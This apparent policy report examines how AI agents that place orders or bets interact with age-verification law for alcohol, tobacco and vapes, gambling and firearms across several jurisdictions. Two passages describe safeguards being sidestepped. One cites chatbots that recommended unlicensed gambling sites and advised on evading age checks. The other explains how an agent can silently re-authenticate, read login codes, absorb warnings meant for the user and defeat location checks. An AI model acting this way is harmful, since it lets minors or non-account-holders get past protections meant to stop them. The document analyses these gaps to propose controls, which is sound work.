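In New South Wales, the rules depend partly on how soon the alcohol is delivered. Under the state's Liquor Act 2007, an online seller that delivers on a later day can generally follow the customer's instructions about where to leave the alcohol. Same-day delivery has stricter rules, which the state tightened from July 2021. The seller must verify the buyer's age at purchase, and the driver must check the recipient's age at the door. The driver must also hand the alcohol to an adult, may not leave it unattended, and must refuse anyone who is intoxicated.

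There is some logic to having stricter rules for same-day delivery, because a teenager who wants alcohol for a party tonight has little use for a case of wine that arrives on Tuesday. The Retail of Alcohol Standards Group makes this point as part of its argument for safe-place deliveries. But the distinction also means, awkwardly, that an agent's choice of seller can determine which rules apply. If a user asks for wine "by the weekend", the stricter rules apply when the agent chooses the fastest seller, but the driver may be able to leave the box outside if the agent chooses a cheaper seller that delivers the next day.

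### One wine order under each set of rules

Suppose a 34-year-old woman asks her agent at noon to order six bottles of Shiraz for delivery that evening. She has an account with a licensed shop that accepts orders from agents and has already verified her age. The table also shows what would happen if her 16-year-old son gave the instruction through her account.

| Place | What the agent changes | What it leaves untouched | If the son gave the instruction |
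|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, if the scanning rule covers the order | It chooses the shop and completes the order form | Somebody must inspect and scan a physical ID | The check stops him only if he has to show his own ID |
| Louisiana | The same | A recipient must pass an age check and sign | The check stops him only if he receives the wine |
| England and Wales | It places an order that relies on the mother's earlier age check | The driver must ask for ID if the customer appears to be under 18 | He may get the wine without meeting anyone, if the driver leaves it in a safe place |
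| New South Wales | It orders through the verified account and, by choosing same-day delivery, brings in the stricter rules | The driver must check an adult recipient | The purchase check accepts his mother's account, but the driver should refuse him |

The agent takes over the same work in all four places, but the consequences are most serious in England and Wales, where a seller can rely on an age check it made months ago and leave the wine on the porch. An order may then go through without anyone seeing the person who wanted it. With an agent, the son may only have to speak to a tablet, whereas before he would have had to order the wine himself through his mother's account.

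A British wine merchant that recognises an agent's order could turn off safe-place delivery for it. That would stop the son if he answers the door, but not if his grandfather does. Asking the account holder for a new digital proof before dispatch would cover both cases, if the request goes to the mother's phone and only she can approve it. This would add a step for every honest customer. Someone who buys a case of wine every month would probably accept this, but someone who adds a bottle to the weekly groceries may well shop elsewhere.

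## Tobacco and vaping products: rules that require more than one check

An American business that ships cigarettes or vapes must check the buyer against an outside database before it accepts the order, then use a delivery method that requires an adult to show ID at the door. An agent can help with the database check but not the ID check. By contrast, an online wine merchant in England can rely on an age check it made months ago. For tobacco sales in the United Kingdom, the difficulty for agents is the age limit. From January 1, 2027, being 18 will no longer be enough to buy tobacco there, because eligibility will depend on the buyer's date of birth instead.

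### Remote sales in the United States

The federal minimum age for buying tobacco, including vapes, has been 21 since December 2019, both in shops and online. Remote sellers must also follow the Prevent All Cigarette Trafficking (PACT) Act, which Congress passed in 2010 to recover unpaid cigarette taxes and make it harder for children to buy tobacco online. Congress extended it to vapes in December 2020.

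The PACT Act applies to "delivery sales", which under the U.S. Code include any online order for the products the Act covers. An order that an agent places online is therefore a delivery sale even if the customer collects it from a shop, but the age checks described below apply only to sellers that mail or ship the products.

The definition of a vape is also broad enough to include devices that deliver only flavour, and liquids, parts and accessories sold separately, so a product filter that looks for the word "nicotine" would miss a replacement coil. The PACT Act does not cover cigars. It also seems not to cover nicotine pouches that contain no tobacco, because the definition of smokeless tobacco requires some tobacco. The minimum age of 21 still applies to both.

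### What the seller must check

The age checks are in the U.S. Code's *Delivery sales* section, 15 U.S.C. 376a.

| Requirement for a seller that ships | Can an agent supply it? | Who must it come from or relate to? |
|---|---|---|
| Full name, birth date and home address, before the seller accepts the order | Yes, from the user's profile | The person placing the order |
| A match for those details in a commercial database | No, the seller runs the search | The purchaser |
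| A delivery method that includes an ID check | It can choose one that the seller offers | The seller |
| A signature and government photo ID at the delivery address | No | The purchaser, or another adult who meets the minimum age |

An agent filling in a buyer's name, birth date and address may enter the wrong person's details. The Code defines a consumer as a person who purchases, and a person as an individual or an organisation, so the agent can't be the buyer. If an American mother shared her account with her son, the agent would probably enter her details even when he placed the order and the seller needed his. An agent working from a shared account should ask who is buying before it fills in the form.

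The database search wouldn't catch this mistake, because the mother's details belong to a real adult. The database must consist mainly of government data and be one that businesses and governments regularly use to verify identity. The seller may not control it or add to it, so a shop can't use its own record of last year's check instead. An age credential on the user's phone doesn't appear to be a substitute, since the law specifies a database search, but a seller could ask for one as well.

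The cautious course for a seller in West Virginia is to check the buyer's details against a suitable database for each order. West Virginia Code's *Age verification requirements* lets a seller confirm those details with a check box if it verified them against such a database when the buyer registered, and an agent could tick that box on every later order. But the same section also requires sellers to meet the federal age-check rules, which forbid accepting an order without verifying the buyer's details, and a state can't waive a federal requirement.

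West Virginia also treats an electronic signature at delivery as enough to satisfy the federal law and doesn't mention ID. A seller that relied on this would take a similar risk.

Tobacco and vape sellers have fewer delivery options than sellers of most goods. *Alcohol and Tobacco Questions and Answers*, from ATF, the federal bureau that enforces the PACT Act, explains that cigarettes generally can't be mailed. Federal law also restricts mailing vapes, so sellers usually need a private carrier. The PACT Act refers to agreements by DHL, UPS and FedEx to block illegal cigarette deliveries to consumers. An agent that looks for the cheapest postage must not be able to change the delivery method on these orders. A single sale or delivery of cigarettes or smokeless tobacco also can't weigh more than ten pounds.

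Whoever signs for the delivery must show a government photo ID. The parcel therefore can't be left on an empty porch, although English law allows this for alcohol. An underage buyer can still get a vape if his grandfather signs for it.

Some states add conditions. The Illinois Compiled Statutes require delivery to the address on the buyer's ID or in the database, and rule out post office boxes. An agent that redirected the parcel to the user's office could make an otherwise lawful delivery unlawful.

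In places that tax tobacco, remote sellers must send tax officials a monthly report with each recipient's name and address, the brand and the quantity. Few people expect this, so an agent should tell its user before ordering.

A seller that knowingly breaks the PACT Act faces up to three years in prison. The civil penalty for a first violation can reach $5,000 or 2 percent of the seller's cigarette and smokeless tobacco sales over the past year, whichever is greater. The Act counts vapes as cigarettes, so a shop with $20 million in such sales could owe $400,000. Carriers have no responsibility under the age-check rules, and states can't require them to check ID. The seller therefore has to arrange the ID check at the door when it books the delivery.

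### When no proof of age is enough

A remote seller must follow the law of the place where the buyer receives the goods, as if the whole sale had happened there. Some states ban remote sales altogether, and the PACT Act expressly leaves those bans in place. *Working to Stop Illegal E-cigarette Sales Transactions* (Bonta, Sunday and colleagues, 2026) lists Connecticut, Oregon, Ohio, Maine and Vermont as states that ban online vape sales to consumers. Even a 50-year-old in Oregon or Maine therefore can't lawfully buy a vape online.

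New York prohibits businesses from shipping cigarettes or vapes to ordinary consumers (New York Public Health Law, *Unlawful shipment or transport of cigarettes and vapor products*, 2020). Breaking a state rule can also break federal law, because the PACT Act requires remote vape sellers to comply with state and local laws on those sales, as Woods (2025) explains in the federal court opinion *City of New York v. EnviroMD*. An agent should therefore check the delivery address before asking for a birth date.

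It must also check the product. Bonta and colleagues, writing to Visa for 24 states, Puerto Rico and New York City, note that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised only 41 vaping products by April 2026, none in a flavour other than tobacco or menthol. Nearly everything online sellers offered was unauthorised. In May 2026 the FDA adopted a policy of not enforcing the authorisation rule against some products with pending applications. Health groups and parents sued in July to overturn it, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Public Health Groups, Pediatricians and Parents Sue FDA* (2026). Even if the policy survives, flavoured vapes will remain unlawful in states that ban them.

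The attorneys general told Visa that the "vast majority" of online vape merchants violate the PACT Act in nearly every respect. If they are right, an agent that picks the cheapest vape will probably pick a seller that breaks the law. The federal government keeps a confidential list of noncompliant sellers and shares it mainly with carriers and state officials, so most operators can't screen sellers against it. An operator that wants to allow vape orders would have to vet a short list of sellers itself.

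States have begun to press the companies that make these sales possible. *Attorney General Ellison calls on Shopify to crack down on e-cigarette sales* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2025) reports that 25 attorneys general and New York City asked Shopify to act against merchants selling illegal vapes. The April 2026 letter sought a meeting with Visa for the same purpose. An operator whose AI agent finds and pays illegal vape sellers would be an obvious next recipient, though neither letter is about AI agents.

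In November 2026, a New York court permanently barred two owners from selling vapes in the state and ordered them to pay $534,550, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Two N.Y. Vape Retailers Get Permanent Ban, $534K in Penalties* (2026). They ran physical shops that had repeatedly reopened under new names after enforcement action. An operator that vets sellers should therefore check who owns each seller, because a list of banned shop names would soon be out of date.

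ATF's *Implementing PATRIOT Act Improvements*, a federal rule published in May 2026, is less relevant to household orders. It lowers the threshold for the federal offence of trafficking in untaxed cigarettes from more than 60,000 cigarettes to more than 10,000 (500 ordinary packs) and adds reporting duties for large delivery sales. It doesn't cover vapes.

### The United Kingdom's Tobacco and Vapes Act

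In England and Wales, the *Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026* makes it an offence to sell to the wrong person but, unlike the PACT Act, mostly leaves sellers to decide how to avoid doing so. Since October 29, 2026, section 10 has banned the sale of vaping and nicotine products to anyone under 18. This includes nicotine pouches, which shops could previously sell to children.

A seller has a defence if it took the steps the government specifies in regulations to verify the customer's age, or if it "otherwise took all reasonable steps" to avoid the offence. If no regulations specify the steps, the seller must rely on the second defence. Unlike alcohol law, the Act gives the seller no separate defence because the customer looked old enough. An agent ticking a box to confirm the buyer's age is very unlikely to count as all reasonable steps, but a reliable check of the actual buyer before the sale might,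 even without a second check at the door.

The Act refers to separate Welsh offences of handing over vapes or nicotine products to under-18s, and tobacco to people born on or after January 1, 2009. A seller delivering to Wales therefore has a reason to check the recipient's age as well as the buyer's, even if it has decided that one check is enough in England. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own parts of the Act.

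The maximum fine for selling to someone below the age limit is £2,500, though enforcement officers can offer a £200 fixed penalty instead. If a seller is convicted and committed at least two other such offences in the previous two years, a court can ban it from selling these products for up to a year. The ban can apply to the seller as well as to particular premises, and an online business couldn't avoid a ban on the seller by moving to another warehouse.

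Since October it has also been an offence to promote tobacco, vapes or nicotine products by giving them away or selling them at a substantial discount, including through coupons. An agent that searches for voucher codes should therefore exclude these products, and should treat a half-price code for a vape as a reason to distrust the seller.

The Act will also require retailers to hold licences, but the ban on unlicensed sales is not yet in force. Ministers must first make regulations to set up the scheme. In England, individuals who sell these products will need a personal licence, and businesses will need a premises licence for places where they store products for sale or supply them to customers. The Act defines supply to include dispatch, so an online seller's warehouse will need a licence even if no customer visits it. As with alcohol, an operator that resold the products itself would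 probably need licences too. Ministers may attach conditions to licences, which would give them another way to set rules for online age checks.

### Why "over 18" won't settle a tobacco sale

The minimum age for buying tobacco in England and Wales is 18 until January 1, 2027. From that date, section 1 of the Act bans the sale of tobacco, herbal smoking products or cigarette papers to anyone born on or after January 1, 2009. People born on that day turn 18 when the ban starts and can then buy wine and vapes, but shops will never be able to lawfully sell them cigarettes.

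| Date of birth | Age on January 1, 2027 | Wine and vapes that day | Tobacco that day | Tobacco later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2008 | 18 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| January 1, 2009 | 18 | Yes | No | No |
| January 2, 2009 | 17 | No | No | No |

An age credential that shows only "over 18" does not distinguish between the first two people, although a shop may sell tobacco to only one of them. At first this problem affects only people born on a single day. By the end of 2027 it affects everyone born in 2009, and the group grows each year. In the summer of 2040, a shop could be allowed to sell cigarettes to only one of two 31-year-old customers born a day apart.

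A seller has to check whether a buyer of wine or vapes is at least 18, and whether a buyer of tobacco was born before 2009. The answer for tobacco never changes, so a trustworthy statement that someone was "born before 2009" would not go out of date. It would also reveal less than a full birth date.

For now, proof that a buyer is over 21 or over 25 also shows that they were born before 2009, so a seller could accept it for tobacco. This works until the end of 2029 for proof of being over 21 and until the end of 2033 for proof of being over 25, but the seller would turn away some younger adults who are allowed to buy.

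For tobacco, an old "over 18" check can be better evidence than a new one. Everyone who was 18 by December 31, 2026 was born before 2009, so a reliable check from 2026 or earlier will remain good evidence if the seller recorded its date. A check from 2028 that returned only "over 18" won't be enough, because the customer could have been born in 2009 or later. A supermarket that stores one "age verified" mark for each customer should therefore keep the date of the check or, better, add a separate mark for tobacco.

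Age estimation will become less useful every year. If a seller allows a seven-year margin, so that its system passes people who look 25 or older in 2027, it would have to raise the pass mark to 28 in 2030 and 35 in 2037 to keep the same margin. A customer born in 2005 will always be only about four years older than the oldest people subject to the ban, and so will always need the second check.

A checkout in England or Wales, or an agent preparing an order for one, can apply the new rule as follows:

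1. Put tobacco, herbal smoking products and cigarette papers in one group, and vapes and nicotine products in another. Remove snus, a type of oral tobacco that shops may not sell to anyone.
2. For the tobacco group, require evidence that the buyer was born on or before December 31, 2008. Accept a verified birth date, a signed "born before 2009" statement, or an "over 18" check dated before 2027.
3. For the vape group, require evidence that the buyer is at least 18 on the day of the sale.
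4. If the only evidence is a current "over 18" proof, continue with the vapes but hold the tobacco until the buyer supplies something better.

The seller still has to make the decision, because the offence is the sale itself. An agent that applies the same test first can save its user a rejected order. It should also ask who the goods are for, since buying tobacco or vapes for someone under the age limit is a separate offence.

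### Cross-border sales in the European Union

The EU's Tobacco Products Directive of 2014 allows member states to ban cross-border distance sales of tobacco to consumers, as France does. Where such sales are legal, the seller must register in its own country and the buyer's before it starts selling. It must also use an age verification system that electronically and unambiguously confirms, at the time of sale, that the buyer meets the minimum age in the buyer's country. The same rules cover e-cigarettes and refill containers.

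A ticked box would not meet the EU standard, whether the user or the agent ticked it. A check at delivery could not replace the one required at the time of sale. An agent could pass on a signed age credential if the destination country accepts that kind of proof, so the EU rule is easier to combine with credentials than the PACT Act, which requires a database search. But the directive covers only cross-border sales, and national law governs the rest. An agent that switches from a domestic shop to a cheaper one abroad may therefore make a lawful order illegal.

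The European Commission began evaluating EU tobacco law in 2022, a usual step before a revision. Until a revision takes effect, sellers must meet the standard in the 2014 directive. Any replacement would have to deal with agents that can compare shops in 27 countries in a few seconds, which few sellers or customers could do when the directive was written.

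## Gambling: an age check made once, when the account is opened

A gambling company checks a customer's age once, when the account is opened, and then relies on the login. American vape sellers have to check the buyer's age before accepting an order and again at delivery, but an online bet has no delivery at which a courier could ask for ID. The single check works as long as the person who logs in is the person the company verified, which is harder to know when an AI agent has the password.

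Few specialised betting agents have succeeded so far. *Sports Betting Goes Agentic* describes Sire, which bets automatically during matches, faster than a person could. Customers buy shares in the results instead of having Sire place separate bets for each customer. Zilliqa, a blockchain company, abandoned its horse-racing agent because coordinating the agent, the crypto wallets and the betting sites took too long. But a general browser agent can in principle log in to a betting site much as it logs in to a shop. OpenAI's ban on gambling listings covers only its shopping features.

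### Great Britain: no deposit before the age check

The *Gambling Act 2005*, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland, makes it an offence to invite, cause or permit someone under 18 to gamble. Lotteries and football pools have separate rules, and private bets are exempt. The maximum penalty is 51 weeks in prison (six months in Scotland), a fine, or both. Any "person" can commit the offence, so it could apply to a parent or an agent's operator as well as a gambling company.

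People charged with this offence have a defence if they prove they took all reasonable steps to determine the individual's age and reasonably believed the individual was old enough to gamble. It is less clear whether a company "permits" gambling that it doesn't know about. *Children gaming*, in Local Government Lawyer, describes a 2016 dispute over this between Blackpool Council and the bookmaker Stan James, after 15- and 16-year-olds sent by the council played betting machines without the staff noticing. A district judge ruled on the question, but district judges' rulings don't bind other courts, so an online company would be unwise to rely on ignorance.

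The Gambling Commission, which licenses gambling companies, adds more specific duties. Its *Remote SR code* requires online companies to verify a customer's age before the customer can deposit money, gamble, or play free versions of gambling games. A separate condition, *Customer identity verification*, requires them to verify at least the customer's name, address and date of birth before the customer gambles, and to take reasonable steps to keep the information accurate.

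An agent can't open an account, deposit £20 and place a bet while the age check is still pending. The rules offer much less protection after the check. The Gambling Commission has reminded companies that the process must show that the customer exists and that the name, address and birth date belong to the same person. If a daughter uses her father's account, his details are still accurate, so the check doesn't reveal that she is the one using it.

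The code may still require companies to do something about agents. Companies must monitor how well their procedures prevent underage gambling, review their age verification systems regularly, and make all reasonable improvements "as technology advances". A company that knows agents are logging in to its accounts would struggle to justify never reviewing a check designed for human visitors. A company that breaches the code can lose its licence.

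### New Jersey and Massachusetts: who is using the account?

New Jersey's minimum age for online gambling is 21. Once a customer has opened an account, the New Jersey Division of Gaming Enforcement's *Internet and Mobile Gaming* rules require the company to check the customer's location at login and at intervals that the regulator approves. After 15 minutes of inactivity, the customer must enter the username and password again. The Division also requires multi-factor authentication, which combines two kinds of evidence, such as a password and a fingerprint. It introduced this to stop criminals from taking over accounts, but it can also make it harder for a child to use a parent's account.

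The rules also require a gambling company's terms to forbid customers from letting anyone else use their accounts, and to forbid the use of "automated computerized software", such as a bot, to play. The company must also warn customers that helping someone under 21 gamble is a crime, and that anyone who does so will be barred from online gambling.

An agent can weaken several of these protections. If it has access to a password manager, it can log in again after each 15-minute break without its user noticing. Any half-hourly pop-ups telling customers how long they have been playing may reach only the agent. An agent running in a data centre may also appear to be in a different state from its user, which would make the location check unreliable.

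A company might notice that someone other than the customer is betting by checking where logins come from. AP's *NJ fines DraftKings $150,000 for allowing proxy betting* reports that DraftKings discovered a second person was using a Florida man's account when someone logged in from Florida and then from New Jersey within minutes. The company warned the man in writing, but also told him and his friend that the friend could keep betting for him by waiting two hours after the man last used the account. In 2022 the Division fined DraftKings $150,000 for negligently allowing the bets. A customer in Newark whose agent runs in Virginia could produce the same pattern of logins, and a company that notices it should find out who is betting instead of suggesting a longer gap between logins.

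A similar case is still open in Massachusetts. The podcaster Bill Simmons was in California, where online sports betting is illegal, and had his daughter's boyfriend place bets in Massachusetts through Simmons's FanDuel account. Simmons explained on his podcast in August 2026 that FanDuel sent a login code to his phone and he passed it on. State law and FanDuel's own rules both prohibit this, according to Boston 25 News' *Mass. regulators investigating Bill Simmons after claims of proxy betting*. A memo from the state regulator, quoted in Defector's *Now We Know How Much Money* (2026), lists 22 bets totalling $21,800 on three dates.

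FanDuel reported the matter, cancelled the bets and took action against the account. On November 5, the Massachusetts Gaming Commission voted to hold a formal hearing with FanDuel, according to Sports Media 101's *Bill Simmons’ Alleged Proxy Bets Land FanDuel in a Hearing* (2026). The commission hasn't announced a penalty, and the case may end without one. A login code proves little about who is using an account if the account holder shares it, and a user who lets an agent read text messages shares every code sent that way.

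### Is an agent's bet the account holder's own?

A bet placed by an AI agent doesn't count as the account holder's own just because the holder supplied the money and decided what to bet on. Simmons was using his own money and account, and FanDuel still cancelled the bets because somebody else had placed them.

Unlike the boyfriend, an agent isn't a person. New Jersey's sports betting rule, *Betting on behalf of another prohibited*, requires people to bet only on their own behalf and bars companies from accepting bets that one person places for another. An adult who tells an agent to put $20 on the Giants is arguably betting for himself with a tool. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, although that case was about hacking laws.

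This is a fairly good answer to the rule against betting for another person, but not to the ban on bots, which appears in New Jersey's rules for internet casino play and makes no exception for software that follows its user's instructions. The state's rules on horse-racing accounts fit even more closely. Under the New Jersey Administrative Code, no person, corporation or other entity may act as an "intermediary, transmitter or agent" in placing bets for an account holder unless the regulator has approved it. An operator is usually a corporation, and its agent sends the user's bet to the betting site. The bet may therefore break the rules because of how it was placed, even if it is the account holder's own.

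The British conditions described above don't mention bots, so whether customers can use one depends largely on each company's terms. FanDuel's terms restrict an account to the customer's personal use, and proxy betting can lead to confiscation of the account and a permanent ban, according to EssentiallySports' *NBA Podcaster Bill Simmons Faces Betting Review After Confession*. FanDuel could apply this restriction to agents, so customers should get the company's written permission before connecting one. Otherwise they may not learn that the company objects until they try to collect their winnings.

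Regulators have paid more attention to the AI gambling companies use than to the agents their customers use. The Australian Communications and Media Authority defines agentic AI in its report *AI and interactive gambling* (2026), but its example is a system that picks an audience and writes promotions for it. The report also mentions tools customers use to analyse sports data and devise betting strategies, and cites a 2025 investigation in which major chatbots often recommended unlicensed gambling sites and gave advice on avoiding age checks. The report is meant to inform the regulator's work and doesn't set a rule for agents that bet.

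New York has proposed a rule that would stop licensed gambling companies from using AI to tailor offers to customers (Tupikova, *New York Proposes Banning AI-Tailored Gambling Offers*, 2026). Maine has no rule on AI in gambling, and its draft online casino code doesn't add one (Tupikova, *Maine Has No Rule on AI in Gambling*, 2026). A gambling company deciding whether it may accept customers' agents will have to work from older rules on bots and account sharing.

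### Prediction markets

A prediction market sells contracts that pay out if an event happens, such as a cut in interest rates or a win for a particular team. To a customer, a contract on a football match looks much like a bet. The platforms and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator, consider these contracts federally regulated financial products, but many states and tribes consider the sports contracts unlawful betting. Courts have ruled both ways, according to Mondaq's *Sports And Gaming Law In The First Half Of 2026* (2026), and the litigation involves more than a dozen states.

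The outcome could change both the minimum age and the rules on agents. When Kalshi, one of the largest prediction markets, introduced sports contracts in 2025, it accepted customers from the age of 18, but New Jersey requires online gamblers to be 21. If federal law displaces state gambling law, a 19-year-old in New Jersey may be able to buy a contract on a match that they couldn't bet on with a sportsbook there. State bans on bots and on betting for others might not apply either. The rule that the CFTC proposed in June 2026 would not ban sports contracts outright, though it is less favourable to contracts on player injuries and individual moments within a game.

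CBS News' *New York City probing Kalshi, Polymarket and other prediction markets* (2026) reports allegations that four major prediction markets target young adults and advertise deceptively. These allegations are about advertising and don't show that minors are getting accounts.

Agents can already trade on these markets with the companies' approval. In September 2026, the investing app Public began letting its users' agents trade Kalshi contracts, as Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*. The user describes a strategy, and the agent turns it into fixed rules, such as buying a contract when its price falls to a certain level. The user must approve these rules before the agent can act, and the agent can't trade outside them.

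This design is good at preventing an agent from misunderstanding its user. It is less useful for checking age, because the approval covers a whole strategy and might come from anyone using a signed-in device. Public gives its users access to Kalshi through its own platform, so it probably checks their age when they open a Public account, possibly years before their first trade. Asking for a fingerprint when the user approves a strategy would tie that approval more closely to the person Public verified.

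### A 15-year-old asks for a bet

Suppose a 46-year-old man in Leeds connects his verified betting account to the assistant on the family's kitchen tablet. On Saturday his 15-year-old daughter asks the assistant to put £10 on Leeds United to win. The assistant places the bet, and the gambling company sees an ordinary bet from her father.

The daughter commits no offence under the Gambling Act by gambling, because that offence applies only to 16- and 17-year-olds, who can be fined. Her father commits an offence if he permits her to gamble, and a parent can't realistically argue that he mistook her age. If he didn't know she could use the account, the case against him is much weaker, though he has probably broken the company's terms by giving others access.

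The gambling company verified its customer as the licence conditions require. It has a reasonable defence if nothing suggested that somebody else was using the account, but a weaker one if it had approved the connection to a shared household device. The agent's operator might have "caused" the girl to gamble, and would struggle to use the reasonable-steps defence if it took no steps to find out who was speaking. No court appears to have decided how the offence applies to an agent.

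In New Jersey, the same request would also violate the bans on sharing accounts and using bots, and a father who knowingly allowed it would commit a crime.

| Control | Would it stop the £10 bet? |
|---|---|
| Age check when the account opens | No, because the father passed it |
| Location check | No, because the father and daughter are in the same house |
| Fresh authentication for each session | Only if the father has to take part and no earlier session is still open |
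| Prompt on each bet | Yes, if it goes to the father's phone and needs his face or fingerprint |
| Spending limit | Only if the limit is below £10 |
| Monitoring for unusual betting | Probably not, because one small bet looks normal |

Fresh authentication checks can miss a change of user. If the father logs in at 2:00 to check the odds and his daughter speaks to the assistant at 2:10, even New Jersey's 15-minute rule wouldn't require a new login. Monitoring is better at detecting larger changes in betting. The Gambling Commission (2026) describes a customer whose high-stakes bets stood out from the account's normal activity, but a £10 bet on the local team would not stand out.

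A prompt on each bet is the best of these controls, provided that it shows the bet and the father has to approve it outside the shared chat. The main drawback is that it slows betting. Someone who wants an agent to bet on the next serve in a tennis match can't stop to approve every bet, so requiring prompts would effectively rule out that use. For a shared household assistant, this seems a small loss, because the assistant could still compare odds and prepare the bet, then leave the father to place it in the gambling company's own app.

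If the company later learns that the daughter placed the bet, British licence conditions require it to return her stake and withhold any winnings. Failing to do so without a reasonable excuse is a separate offence under the Act.

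## Firearms and ammunition: sales the buyer must complete in person, and sales that need not be

An American who orders a gun online generally has to collect it from a licensed dealer, who checks the buyer's ID and runs a background check. An agent can therefore find and order the gun but can't complete the purchase. Ammunition sales are much less restricted. In many states a seller can ship ammunition to the buyer's home, and federal law doesn't expressly require the seller to ask the buyer's age.

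### From the order to the dealer's counter

Suppose a 30-year-old woman in Ohio asks her agent to find a used deer rifle for under $600. The agent finds one at a shop in Missouri and pays for it. The shop can't ship the rifle to her house, so it sends the gun to a licensed dealer near her. She must go there in person to prove her identity, undergo a background check and pick it up, as Mother Jones' *A new Trump administration rule could transform gun sales* (2026) explains.

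At the counter, the buyer fills in and signs federal Form 4473, giving personal details and answering questions about whether the law bars them from having a gun. The dealer then contacts the FBI's National Instant Criminal Background Check System or, in some states, a state agency. If no decision arrives within three business days, federal law lets the dealer hand over the gun. The wait can be up to ten business days for a buyer under 21.

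| Step | Can an agent do it? |
|---|---|
| Search, compare and reserve | Yes |
| Order and pay | Yes, if the seller and the platform allow it |
| Choose the dealer who will receive the gun | Yes, after confirming that the dealer accepts transfers |
| Appear at the counter with ID | No |
| Answer and sign Form 4473 | No, the buyer must do this |
| Run the background check | No, the dealer does this |
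| Take the gun | No |

The agent pays for the rifle before its user has passed the background check. If she fails, she may owe the Missouri shop a restocking fee and the local dealer a transfer fee. The agent should find out about both fees before it orders, or reserve the rifle instead of paying for it.

These steps apply to licensed dealers. Federal law doesn't require private sellers to run background checks, although some states do. If an agent switches from a dealer's website to a cheaper private listing, the sale may involve neither an ID check nor a background check. OpenAI's listing rules don't allow agents to search for guns, but an operator that does allow it should limit the search to licensed dealers.

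ATF, which regulates gun dealers, has relaxed several rules this year but has not removed the in-person step. In October 2026 it stopped requiring federal approval and registration for silencers and short-barreled rifles and shotguns. Sales of these items still require Form 4473 and a background check, according to National Law Review's *ATF Stops Requiring Certain NFA Approvals and Registrations*.

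### The minimum ages, and the dispute over handguns

The federal minimum age depends on the product and the seller. States can set a higher one, and the handgun limits have some exceptions, such as supervised target practice.

| Product | From a licensed dealer | From a seller without a federal licence |
|---|---|---|
| Rifle or shotgun | 18 | No federal minimum |
| Handgun | 21, in dispute | 18 |
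| Rifle or shotgun ammunition | 18 | No federal minimum |
| Handgun ammunition | 21, in dispute | 18 |

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the ban on dealers selling handguns to buyers aged 18 to 20 is constitutional. In January 2025 the Fifth Circuit held that it violates the Second Amendment, according to Snell & Wilmer's *Reese v. ATF* (2025). The Fourth Circuit upheld it that June, as Gun Tests' *Big Win* reports. The Justice Department (2025) chose not to take the Fifth Circuit's decision to the Supreme Court.

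A district judge issued an injunction on January 27, 2026, to carry out that decision. It protects only residents of Texas, Mississippi and Louisiana who already belonged to the groups that had sued, according to *Young Gun Buyers Win In Court* (Jenkins, 2026). The groups have appealed, seeking a broader injunction.

On September 18, 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the federal ban on selling handguns to adults under 21 is unconstitutional and that it can't enforce the ban, according to the Associated Press' *Ban on selling handguns to young adults under 21 is unconstitutional* (2026). The opinion also covers handgun ammunition but isn't legally binding, according to CBS News' *DOJ says ban on selling handguns to young adults under 21*. It doesn't change state age limits.

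The Supreme Court hasn't ruled on the federal minimum age for buying handguns. Duke Center for Firearms Law's *SCOTUS Gun Watch 9/21/2026* (2026) listed one petition about age limits for 18- to 20-year-olds for the justices' September conference. The center's *SCOTUS Gun Watch 11/30/2026* (2026) listed 32 gun cases for December 4 and 11, none of them about age.

For now, a dealer's website should keep its minimum age for handguns at 21. The groups that sued say they have seen no evidence that ATF has told dealers to process sales to younger buyers, and a later administration could withdraw the Justice Department's opinion. A dealer also can't tell from a birth date whether the injunction covers a 19-year-old in Houston, because that depends on a membership list from January.

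### Who is the actual buyer when an agent places the order?

In a straw purchase, someone buys a gun for another person while telling the dealer they are the real buyer. The leading case is *Abramski v. United States*, a 2014 Supreme Court decision. Bruce Abramski, a former police officer in Virginia, offered to buy a Glock handgun for his uncle because he expected a police discount. His uncle sent him a $400 check. Abramski stated on Form 4473 that he was the "actual transferee/buyer", and later transferred the gun to his uncle through a dealer in Pennsylvania.

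Both men could legally own a gun, so Abramski argued that his answer made no difference. The Court rejected this argument 5–4. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that ID and background checks achieve little if the dealer runs them on someone standing in for the real buyer. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, thought the law covered the person at the counter and didn't stop one eligible adult from buying for another.

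A user who orders a gun through an agent is still the actual buyer if they want the gun, pay for it and collect it, and they can truthfully say so on the form. Unlike Abramski, the agent never stands at the counter or tells the dealer anything about who will own the gun.

Shared accounts are more of a problem. Suppose a 19-year-old tells the family's assistant to order a pistol with his savings, and the assistant names his father, the account holder, as the person collecting it. If the father goes to the dealer, signs as the actual buyer and gives his son the pistol, he has done much the same as Abramski. If the father had instead chosen and paid for the pistol himself as a birthday present, he would generally have been the actual buyer, because ATF treats genuine gifts differently.

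An agent should ask who will own the gun and whose money will pay for it before it names the person who will collect it. If the user wants someone else to sign for a gun that the user is buying, the agent should not proceed with the order. Users should also expect their conversation with the agent to leave a record that prosecutors could use, unlike a spoken conversation at home.

In 2022 Congress created a separate straw-purchasing offence with a maximum sentence of 15 years. It covers buying for people who can't legally have guns, such as most people with felony convictions, and for people who plan to use the gun in a serious crime. Being too young to buy from a dealer doesn't put someone in either group, so the false-statement charge used against Abramski remains important when someone buys a gun for a person under the age limit.

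ATF proposed a new Form 4473 in May 2026. According to AmmoLand's *ATF Draft Form 4473 Changes Marijuana Question* (2026), it would replace the "actual transferee/buyer" question with one that names straw purchases, and buyers would state whether the gun is for themselves or a gift. Everytown for Gun Safety (2026), a gun control group, objects that the changes would make straw purchasers harder to prosecute. The gift options should help honest families, but "straw purchase" is a legal term, and buyers can more plausibly say they misunderstood it than a plain question about who the buyer is.

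### A proposal to remove the counter

Federal law already lets dealers ship guns to buyers in the same state who don't appear in person. ATF's regulations limit this to transfers exempt from a background check. ATF's *Revising Non-Over-the-Counter Firearms Transaction Requirements* would lift that limit. It was still a proposal in October 2026, when Mother Jones reported ATF's estimate that as many as half of all gun buyers might choose a fully remote sale.

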